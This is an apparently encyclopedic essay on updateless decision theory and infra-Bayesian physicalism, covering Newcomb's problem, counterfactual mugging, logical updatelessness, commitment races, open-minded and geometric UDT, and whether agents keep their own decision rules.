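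A hypothesis describes both what programs return and what state the physical world is in. In a simple model of Newcomb's problem, the only program is the one that computes the agent's choice, and the physical state is whether the opaque box is full. If the predictor is 95% accurate, the hypothesis is that the box is full with probability 0.95 if the program returns "one box" and 0.05 if it returns "two boxes". The hypothesis doesn't specify how likely each output is, so it is represented by the set of all probability distributions that fit these two conditions.

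The bridge transform then calculates which programs the world runs. Roughly, a program runs if the physical state reveals something about its output. For a program with two possible outputs, let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions over physical states x that go with them. The distance between the two distributions is

d = ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₂(x)|

where the sum runs over the states. Kosoy and Appel prove that the program goes unrun with a probability of at most 1 − d. In the example, d = ½ × (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9, so the agent's program runs in the filling of the box with a probability of at least 0.9.

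The rock's states are the same whatever S returns, so d is zero and the transform gives no reason to count the rock as an instance. The same is true of a predictor who looks only at nationality. Relabelling the states doesn't change d, so d is the same for a calculator with an unusual minus sign as for an ordinary one. The formula also gives a value for k, the weight that an agent earlier placed on the box following her choice.

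All this depends on the two distributions, though, which come from the agent's hypothesis. If she believed that the rock's temperature varied with her choice, the transform would find her program in the rock. A prior that favours simple laws should make that belief very improbable, but in 2021 Kosoy and Appel still listed defining such a prior as future work.

If a hypothesis already settles what a program returns, the transform counts that program as running, whatever the physical state. Kosoy says, for example, that the universe is always running 2 + 2. With ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, nearly every program would always count as running, so she thinks the theory needs sets of distributions.

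So which programs run seems to depend on what the agent doesn't know. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this may be less subjective than it seems. An agent who has learned a mathematical fact is part of the universe, so the state of the universe now reveals that fact, and anyone who knows that she is rational has to agree. They wanted to prove theorems about such agreement but hadn't done so. The theory therefore has a good answer to the problem of the rock for agents who share a hypothesis, but there is no general proof that different agents will find the same programs.

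### Supposing a policy and scoring it

To consider one-boxing, the agent discards every distribution in which her program returns "two boxes". In those that remain, the box is full with probability 0.95. This works only because she had no settled probability for her own choice. If her hypothesis made two-boxing certain, supposing that she one-boxes would leave no distributions. The formalism scores an empty set as a perfect outcome, so any action she was certain not to take would get a perfect score. The agent must therefore keep Knightian uncertainty about her own future behaviour, which is a little like the ignorance about herself that the chicken rule imposed.

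Kosoy and Appel disagree with UDT about which instances an agent chooses for. In UDT, the agent supposes that her program follows the policy on every input. They think this makes her responsible for too much, because someone could run her program on fake memories of things she never did. An agent who gives weight to such runs can't trust her own memory, so she isn't guaranteed to learn anything. In their version, the policy applies only to histories in which the world really computed her earlier choices. They call this definition tentative.

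In symbols, the loss of a policy π, which the agent tries to make as small as possible, is

Loss(π) = Σ ζᵢ × max E[L(y, α)]

Here ζᵢ is the prior weight of hypothesis i, and the maximum is over the distributions consistent with π that the bridge transform produces from that hypothesis. The loss function L depends on y, the outputs of all the programs, and on α, the facts about those outputs that the physical world reveals, but not directly on fields or particles.

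Kosoy and Appel hold that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out rather than to the processes themselves. A selfish agent assigns losses to runs of her own program on various histories. An agent who wants diamonds assigns losses to simulations of whatever physics she used to define "diamond". Either agent can replace her theory of the physical world without reinterpreting what she wants, which solves part of Dai's translation problem. But someone still has to specify which computations matter. For human values, Kosoy and Appel can only imagine a loss function based on the "theory of people" implicit in our brains.

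### Why more is never worse

We can use the bridge transform to show that a program runs, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. Since the agent assumes the worst that her hypothesis allows, this limitation has an odd effect on her values.

Suppose the agent cares only about being in a red room, which is agony, and being in a green room, which is pleasant. Kosoy uses this case to explain the principle, and the numbers here are only for illustration. The second column gives the losses the agent would like to use. Kosoy and Appel prove that she might as well use the third column, which gives each outcome the worst loss among that outcome and all those in which more computations run.

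| Which experiences the world runs | Intended loss | Effective loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 7 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |

She intended to prefer nothing at all to agony alone, but she now treats them as equally bad. She also won't pay anything to stop someone from adding the red room to a world that already has the green one. This is the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make an outcome worse.

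Under the monotonicity principle, death is the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of her is never bad, however miserable its life. Kosoy and Appel define selfishness so that only the best-off copy counts. They admit that this definition is somewhat arbitrary, but don't say the same of the principle. For an agent who cares about the whole world, nothing is worse than the world's destruction. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) objects that the principle contradicts the conviction that creating people who suffer is bad. The post also argues that, with some reasonable extra assumptions, the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, so dropping the physicalist part wouldn't remove it.

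Kosoy and Appel think the practical damage might be small. An AI system that used a person's values in this form would fail when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, and by then something else must already have gone badly wrong. That is somewhat reassuring to an engineer, but it doesn't make the principle a believable account of what people value.

### Ways out of monotonicity

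Kosoy and Appel at first thought the most plausible explanation was that humans aren't physicalist agents. Nothing in our evolution required us to be, and people took centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. We might then model a human as an infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary boundary between herself and the world. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy adds that such an agent doesn't need her own source code, which removes another item from Dai's list of open problems. But she suspects that such agents always end up believing they live in a simulation.

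Another option is to change the bridge transform. A simple repair would keep only the distributions in which as little computation as possible runs. This would break the rule that a more detailed description of the world should only narrow the agent's beliefs about programs, and Kosoy and Appel expect that it would interfere with learning.

One could also say that nobody is certain that death is the end. Someone who prefers death to agony would then be giving some probability to an afterlife. Or one could accept the principle and conclude that experiences worse than death don't matter or perhaps don't exist. Kosoy says she doesn't like this last solution at all but feels compelled to keep it in mind.

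*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) takes the second route, with new definitions that remove the requirement. One way to do this is to assume that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must. The agent can then value things more or less as she likes, but observation still can't make her confident that a program isn't running.

Kosoy had hoped that the theory would settle how an agent with copies should act. If the theory allows any preferences at all, she says, this becomes a matter of preference again, as it was for Dai. She still thinks that her programme supports the intuition behind UDT, though not any of the old attempts to formalise it. Dai was not persuaded, and still regarded most of the problems he had raised himself as wide open. In his experience, new problems usually turn up when a philosophical problem seems close to being solved.

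### An infra-Bayesian agent plays Newcomb's problem

Kosoy claimed in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism formally solves a very large class of the problems UDT was invented for, including counterfactual mugging. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working infra-Bayesian agent. Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards, and usually assumes that the environment responds to the program's actions, not to its policy. This agent compares whole policies, including randomised ones, and picks the one whose worst-case result is best.

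In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy a, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + 1 − a. The average reward is therefore

10 × [p(2a − 1) + 1 − a] + (1 − p)

This rises with p when a is above 0.55 and falls when a is below it. The threshold is higher than Lewis's because the small prize is a larger fraction of the large one. Aryal and colleagues varied the accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and averaged over 1,000 episodes. The agent two-boxed below 0.55, one-boxed above it, and earned the best possible average at every accuracy tested.

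This test is weaker evidence than it sounds. The agent starts with the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn. Because nothing is uncertain, its worst case equals the expected value. An EDT agent would make the same choices. Aryal and colleagues reply that EDT gets the right answer for the wrong reason and can choose badly in similar problems. The test does show that an agent can represent a world that responds to its policy and choose well there, but the programmers, not the agent, found the connection between the policy and the prediction.

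The agent's update rule is closer to what is distinctive about UDT. Each member of its set scores a reward function f as λE[f] + b, where λ is a weight and b is an offset. When an observation rules out a branch of events, the agent adds the value of that branch to b instead of discarding it. In counterfactual mugging with a starting balance of $100, an agent that sees tails and considers paying would carry over ½ × $10,100 = $5,050 from heads and add nothing from tails. If it considers refusing, it carries over $50 from heads and adds $50 from tails. These totals are the same as those calculated from the prior.

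However, the agent then rescales its set. If the set has only one member, rescaling removes the offset and leaves ordinary Bayesian updating. Offsets can affect a choice only if they differ between members. The Newcomb test doesn't use the rule, since the agent observes nothing before it chooses.

Choosing by the worst case can also reduce the reward an agent earns. In another experiment, one of two arms gave a reward more often than the other, but in risky worlds that arm sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent's prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret (the reward it lost compared with the best policy) was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for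 the Bayesian agent.

### An agent who predicts herself

An agent could instead learn which parts of the world are correlated with her choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised agent who predicts her own actions as well as her observations. Each of her hypotheses describes a complete universe that contains her, so what she learns about her policy can be evidence about her environment, and vice versa.

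Suppose an agent is about to play Dai's prisoner's dilemma. She assigns probability 0.4 to universes where both players cooperate, 0.4 to universes where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. If she cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8, so her expected payoff is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8. If she defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.2, so her expected payoff is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. She therefore cooperates, without having read anyone's code or decided whether both players run the same algorithm.

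The coupling can come from the agent's prior instead of being put in by hand. Meulemans and colleagues give their agent a Solomonoff prior, under which universes with shorter descriptions are more probable. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both. They prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. In practice, the similarity might come from a shared origin, as with AI systems built on one base model, or from separate agents arriving at the same solution.

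Her predictions become accurate if the true universe is among her hypotheses. This is hard to arrange when the universe contains other agents who are predicting her. Meulemans and colleagues manage it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. They show that such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to her own beliefs, including her beliefs about how her choices correlate with other agents' choices. But her predictions of what happens can be accurate while her beliefs about actions she never takes remain wrong, so the five-and-ten problem could still arise.

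This approach recovers UDT's cooperation between copies and extends it to agents who are only similar, without Dai's assumption that the agent can read her own source code. It relies on evidential reasoning, so the agent may still treat her choice as a symptom of something that her reasoning doesn't control. Unlike a UDT agent, she also updates on every observation before choosing, so she would keep her $100 once she knew that Omega's coin had landed tails.

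## Which prior, and how much to ignore

An agent who updates can recover from a poor prior, because enough evidence will outweigh it. A UDT agent always scores her policies by the same prior, so a bad one does her more harm. She can still learn, as she does in the urn problem, but only where policies that respond to evidence score well under her prior. It is also unclear how much she has to ignore when she compares policies. If she ignores the result of a coin toss, perhaps she should also ignore mathematical facts she has worked out.

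### A mugging on a digit of π

Suppose Omega uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid if the digit had been even. Before she calculates the digit, she gives each case a probability of one half, so a policy of paying gains her $4,950 on average, as it does with a coin. Once she has calculated that the digit is even, paying just costs her $100.

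Under logical updatelessness, she judges policies from a state that also ignores mathematical facts she has since worked out, so she pays. The main argument for this concerns agents who build other agents. Suppose a slow AI system has to write the program that will meet Omega, and the system will keep the winnings. The system can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program should pay is then equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The system accepts the bet, so it writes a program that pays. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) concludes that a smart agent who refuses to pay is in some sense inconsistent, because a less capable agent would not have built her that way.

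A logically updateless agent can still learn logical facts and use them. According to the workshop notes, she should pay Omega but calculate the digit if someone offers her an ordinary bet on it. Suppose she wins $100 for answering correctly whether the digit is odd and loses $100 for answering wrongly. Guessing blindly earns nothing on average and calculating first earns $100, so calculating is the better policy even under a prior that gives each answer a probability of one half.

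The same argument for paying works for the hundredth digit of π, the tenth, and in principle 2 + 2 = 4, as long as some more ignorant predecessor of the agent would have accepted the bet. Demski finds paying less compelling for digits near the beginning of π, and most people probably agree. But the digits get harder to calculate gradually, so no particular digit marks the point where the agent should stop paying.

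The problem may not be well defined. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* points out that if the digit is odd, an agent who checks it will find that it is odd, so there is no fact about what she would have done after verifying that it was even. If Omega predicts her choice by simulating her and telling her that the digit is even, she can beat Omega by calculating the digit herself. She pays only if it is odd, since that result would reveal that she is in the simulation. This policy is worth ½ × 10,000 = $5,000, slightly more than always paying. To prevent this, Omega would have to insert a false result into the simulated agent's calculation, and she would then be choosing a policy for a case in which her own arithmetic has failed.

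### Simulating the predictor

In the version of Newcomb's problem that troubled Drescher, the predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of her decision theory and abilities. The agent, however, can fully simulate the predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes this as a kind of problem in which more computing power seems to hurt, and mentions a formal model of it by Slepnev.

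If she runs the simulation before choosing, she learns what the predictor predicted. She then treats the prediction as a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on her choice, and takes both boxes. The predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so she gets $1,000. A slower agent who couldn't finish the simulation would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

Simulating the predictor is much like looking into the box in transparent Newcomb, and logical updatelessness treats it the same way. It judges policies by what the agent expected before she ran the simulation. At that point she expected the prediction to match her policy, because the predictor bases it on what an agent like her would do. The policy "take one box, whatever the simulation shows" is therefore worth close to $1,000,000. She can still run the simulation, as long as the result doesn't change her choice.

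For this to work, her starting point must include enough mathematics to show that the predictor is reasoning about her policy, but not so much that it includes the prediction. Demski and Martín Soto built a version of UDT on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved statements. They found that what the agent should update on remained a free parameter.

### A prior that knows too little mathematics

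An agent who ignored all mathematics couldn't work out which policy has the highest expected utility. If she takes her prior from an early stage of logical induction, she can calculate expected utilities, but her probabilities can be almost anything because she has had no time to make them coherent. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible" and say that policies chosen using it would be basically arbitrary. She could follow a stupid strategy forever because she was once wrong about mathematics, and Cole Wyeth makes this a central criticism of existing versions of UDT.

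Thinking also creates a technical obstacle, because it changes her beliefs even when she observes nothing new. Her policy therefore has to specify what to do in every state of belief she might reach, but a sentence listing all her current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which she has assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" adds rules for such long sentences. Even with those rules, she still needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if she took a given action in one of those states.

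The alternatives she has to consider are also stranger than those in an ordinary mugging, where a world in which the coin landed the other way is at least coherent. A world in which an even digit of π is odd contradicts the rest of arithmetic, and some contributors to LessWrong give such worlds no weight at all. Even if the weight only records her former uncertainty, she still has to say what would follow if the digit were odd, and nobody has a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals.

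Demski and colleagues hope to limit the harm from a bad prior by having the agent act as if she had updated wherever that is advantageous. They illustrate this with a mugging that uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega shows her some demonstration tosses, then makes the toss that counts. It asks her for $10 if that toss lands heads and may give her $100 if it lands tails.

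Suppose that on tails, Omega considers only what she would have done after the demonstration she actually saw. She should pay if the probability of heads, given that demonstration, is below 10/11. After nine heads in nine tosses, that probability is exactly 10/11, and after a tenth head it is 11/12, so she refuses. If Omega instead gives her the $100 on tails with a probability equal to her overall probability of paying across all possible demonstrations, she should pay however many heads she has seen, because paying after any demonstration raises her chance of the reward when the coin lands tails.

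A UDT agent therefore responds to the demonstration just as an updating agent would, except where Omega's reward depends on what the UDT agent would do after other demonstrations. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for what an agent learns by thinking. They don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

### Racing to commit

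Ignoring information can also lead to disaster when several agents do it at once. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. Suppose a driver gets 0 if she dares and the other swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other dares, and −10 if both dare. If the other driver knows that she will swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. If she visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window before he decides, he swerves and she gets 0.

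She therefore has a reason to commit before she learns what he will do. Even thinking about him is risky, since she might conclude that he will dare and then feel bound to swerve. So she may commit to daring after very little thought. If he reasons the same way, they crash. This is a commitment race, and UDT seems to encourage it. Demski describes a UDT agent as wanting to move first in every game while also understanding how everyone else will respond, which two such agents can't both do.

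Bargaining raises a milder version of the problem. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai imagines two people with different goals who are building an AI together, and describes three options without saying which is right. They could agree now on how much weight the AI should give to each goal, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know the relevant mathematical facts. They could let the AI set the weights later by a formal bargaining rule. Or they could bargain as though they knew even less than they do now.

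In 2024 Soto argued that such cases involve a basic trade-off. Letting your actions depend on new information helps you adapt, but it also lets other agents influence you through that information. Ignoring the information protects you from this influence, but leaves you stuck with any mistakes in your prior. Soto argues that you can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything you had learned, so other agents could still exploit it. If the decision didn't depend on what you had learned, you would be updateless again.

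Soto was answering people who expect superintelligent AI systems to avoid conflict simply by being updateless. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most such systems would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and so coordinate easily. It isn't clear that competition would favour updateless agents either. They do very well when their priors are right but can do very badly otherwise, so more cautious agents might outlast them, as cautious gamblers outlast those who stake everything on each favourable bet. But agents who always adapt to others might be exploited and lose most of their resources.

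Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning. She responds to each piece of information as her past self would have wanted, so knowing more doesn't set her against her counterparts in other branches. The only exception he allows is another agent who punishes her for knowing something, even though doing so leaves him worse off. Soto agreed that the agent can learn freely, and said that the difficulty is deciding in advance which actions should depend on what she learns. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and their policies may conflict in ways that harm them both.

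Yudkowsky seems right about a single agent who can foresee her possible situations. Soto himself notes that someone who knew exactly when a digit of π would be useful could plan to use it then and ignore it otherwise. But Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address two agents who each expect the other to give way. Greater intelligence might not help them, because the agents they face would be more intelligent too. Soto compares this to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve.

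Another reader proposed being updateless about observations but always updating on calculations. Agents would then have no reason to avoid thinking. They would lose money to Omega when it used digits of π, but the reader doubted that such cases would be common. Soto answered that observations and calculations can't be sharply separated, and that other agents might still benefit from ignoring what they had calculated. The proposal gives a clear stopping point, which full logical updatelessness lacks, but it leaves Drescher's agent with $1,000.

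### Open-minded updatelessness

Some mistakes in a prior are omissions. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents who have not thought of a relevant possibility. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to her original plan when a new possibility occurs to her. This can be foolish, and sometimes the plan gives her no guidance, as when she discovers halfway through a board game that the move she planned is illegal.

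When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she instead adopts the prior she now thinks she should have had at the start. She then follows whichever policy consistent with her past actions looks best under that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because she gives the new possibility a starting probability but doesn't condition on her observations.

Macé and colleagues apply the rule to Chicken. The agent faces a driver who can predict her policy perfectly, and she thinks he will respond to it sensibly. She therefore plans to dare whatever he does, expecting him to swerve. When she sees him dare, she first considers that he might be crazy and dare regardless of her policy. Let c be the starting probability she now gives to him being crazy. A policy of always daring is worth −10c, and a policy of swerving if he dares is worth −1. She should swerve if c is above 1/10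 and dare otherwise. If she had updated on seeing him dare, she would swerve whatever c was.

The rule lets a sane driver exploit her. Suppose c is one half. He can foresee that if he dares, she will think of the crazy type and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a second rule, under which she keeps her old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her in this way. She would then dare, for an expected payoff of −5 under her revised prior, compared with −1 for swerving. They prefer the first rule, and with these numbers it's hard to disagree, because being exploited occasionally is better than crashing half the time.

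They leave open how she should choose the revised prior. One popular principle keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, but discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. They also acknowledge that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, for example because other agents find a fixed policy easier to predict and so take it more seriously.

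### Demski's defence

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski (2024) argues for revising the prior even when nothing new has occurred to the agent. He imagines Omega returning every week to ask the agent for another $100, based on the same coin toss each time. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid. A UDT agent pays forever. Demski expects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for having given up so much for a world that never existed.

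This example mostly persuades people who already doubt UDT, as Demski admits. One reader said that it was just like a single mugging that asks for a recurring payment. His second example is stronger. Suppose the agent's prior gives some weight to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update and refuse muggings. If this world has weight w and the reward is worth R dollars, she should refuse Omega on Earth when

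w × R > (1 − w) × 4,950

If the lizards' world has a weight of one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion is enough to make her refuse. She can refuse because of the lizards even when she is certain that she is on Earth. People who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assume that the prior contains no such worlds, but a prior broad enough to learn from may well contain many.

A reader objected that an ordinary Bayesian has the same problem. Such a Bayesian might never eat apples because her prior gives a high probability to a god who rewards people after death for avoiding them. Demski replied that evidence can at least make an updating agent abandon this hypothesis, while a UDT agent keeps giving it the same weight. Another reader expected other worlds with opposite rewards to cancel out the lizards. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything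 would cancel.

He offers two conditions that a learning agent might satisfy. Let Pₙ be her original prior updated on her first n observations.

- "Learning-UDT" requires that for every n, there is a time after which all her decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.
- "Eventual learning" requires her to follow UDT with a prior that includes her observations up to some earlier point, and this point must keep moving forward without limit.

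To illustrate the second condition, suppose she always uses the beliefs she would have had ten years ago. She pays Omega weekly for ten years, then stops, because her prior now includes the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, she would keep paying, because each toss would be too recent to be in her prior. Demski doesn't insist on either condition, and he leaves open whether an ordinary UDT agent with a broad enough prior could satisfy the first.

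Demski himself raises the obvious objection that this agent is dynamically inconsistent, because in the ninth year she would want to bind herself to go on paying. He answers that she has a reason to ignore old information only if her prior was good, and that we don't know exactly what our own prior is or should be. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) suggests that the losses from inconsistency could be small. It shows that someone who almost always follows Bayes' rule, and only rarely replaces a model that has failed a test, is vulnerable only to small Dutch books. But that result concerns statistical inference, and it may not hold for an agent facing someone who predicts when she will revise her prior.

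### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's 2024 defence also suggested treating the parts of a prior as parties to a negotiation. Suppose one coin toss governs five visits from Omega, and the agent starts with $500 however the coin lands. If she chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of her final wealth in the two branches, she pays twice. The branch that benefits ends with $20,500 and the other with $300, a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives 6,100,000, and paying all five times gives zero.

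*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) turns this idea into a definite rule. In its example, an AI system doesn't yet know whether humans value puppies or rainbows, each with prior probability one half, but will soon be able to find out. A world full of puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and a world full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Making whichever one humans value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50, so a UDT agent learns what humans want and acts on it.

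The result changes if people who value puppies would value them just as much in a world where humans valued rainbows, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is now worth ½ × 200 = 100, while making whatever humans value in each world is still worth 95, so a UDT agent makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

Geometric UDT prevents this by giving each hypothesis H a guarantee. It starts from π₀, the policy that an updating agent would follow, and chooses the policy π that maximises the product

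Π (E[U | H, π] − E[U | H, π₀])

Each factor is what one hypothesis gains compared with the fallback π₀. This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which never leaves a party worse off than if the negotiation had failed. (The rule has to state this explicitly, as a reader pointed out, because two losses multiplied together give a positive number.)

In the rainbow example, the fallback gives 90 to the puppy hypothesis and 100 to the rainbow hypothesis. Neither can gain without the other losing, so the agent follows the fallback and makes what humans in her world value. Suppose instead that puppies were twice as easy to make in the rainbow world, and rainbows twice as easy in the puppy world. The agent would then make puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, a trade that would give 180 to the puppy hypothesis and 200 to the rainbow hypothesis.

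A reader objected that if humans have nosy values, always making rainbows is correct. That is true if policies are judged by expected utility under the original prior, and geometric UDT gives up 5 units by that measure. Demski replies that humans have true values, even if nobody can yet say what they are, and that a policy which ignores them in one of the two cases would be a catastrophe. It is reasonable to prefer a guarantee over a higher average, but UDT was meant to maximise the average.

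The rule also depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying loses $100 under tails with no return, so the agent refuses. If both belong to a single hypothesis about Omega, paying gains $4,950 in expectation under that hypothesis, so she pays. Demski points out that the rule also fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product can never rise above zero, and the rule can't recommend a change that would be an improvement under other hypotheses.

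### Whether an agent would keep her own rule

When Demski wrote his defence in 2024, he knew of no proof that a UDT agent would choose to remain one. *Understanding Trust*, which he and colleagues wrote in 2025, gives some. In it, a property "tiles" if an agent who has it does not want to change it in her later self.

For UDT1.1, Demski and colleagues need only assume that a policy's value depends on how the agent behaves, not on how she comes to behave that way. Any policy that involves rewriting herself is then worth the same as one that produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so she never strictly prefers to modify herself. They don't find this very satisfying, because she chose everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

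UDT1 chooses one action at a time, so the agent has to trust choices that she hasn't yet made. They first prove that she doesn't want to modify herself if she never gets stuck in a bad combination of choices, as UDT1 can in the coin game that pays $10 or $20. This assumption does nearly all the work, so they prove another version in which she reasons about her own procedure. It requires five assumptions:

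- Each modification changes her response to only one other observation, and can't force a further modification.
- Modifying herself is worth the same as pretending to, given that she would later take the chosen action anyway.
- She knows that she follows UDT1, though she needn't know what she will choose.
- She expects her later choice, made on its own, to match the best choice made jointly with her present one.
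- She expects leaving a choice to her later calculation to be worth at least as much as the best choice she could specify now.

The last assumption is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. None of the theorems covers an agent who is updateless about mathematics. They have only conjectures for that case, and Demski's earlier work with Soto produced neither a good version of UDT nor a proof of this kind.

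A reader of Demski's defence had already questioned whether the value of a policy depends only on behaviour. Suppose a person decides today how an AI will act in a thousand years. Her decision might be correlated mostly with those of other humans, while the AI's own decision, made then, would be correlated with those of other AIs. She could therefore have a reason to fix the AI's choice in advance, even if both followed UDT. Demski accepted that his approach has to assume such cases don't arise. The theorems also don't help to choose a prior, because an agent with a terrible prior can satisfy their assumptions and keep its rule just as firmly.

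Wyeth thinks UDT puts too much weight on this kind of consistency. Updateless theorists disagree about when an agent's commitments should begin. On the strongest view, they should begin before she existed, when she knew nothing about the universe. Wyeth would instead have her use EDT to choose a policy based on everything she currently knows, an approach called "Son of EDT". She would do well in problems like Newcomb's as long as she had anticipated them, and Wyeth thinks that is all we can reasonably ask.

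This replaces the original prior with a better-informed one but doesn't entirely remove the problem. An agent that can rewrite itself from the moment it is created might commit itself while it still knows almost nothing. Wyeth admits this but blames the circumstances rather than EDT, arguing that letting any newly created agent modify itself would be unsafe unless someone could undo the changes.
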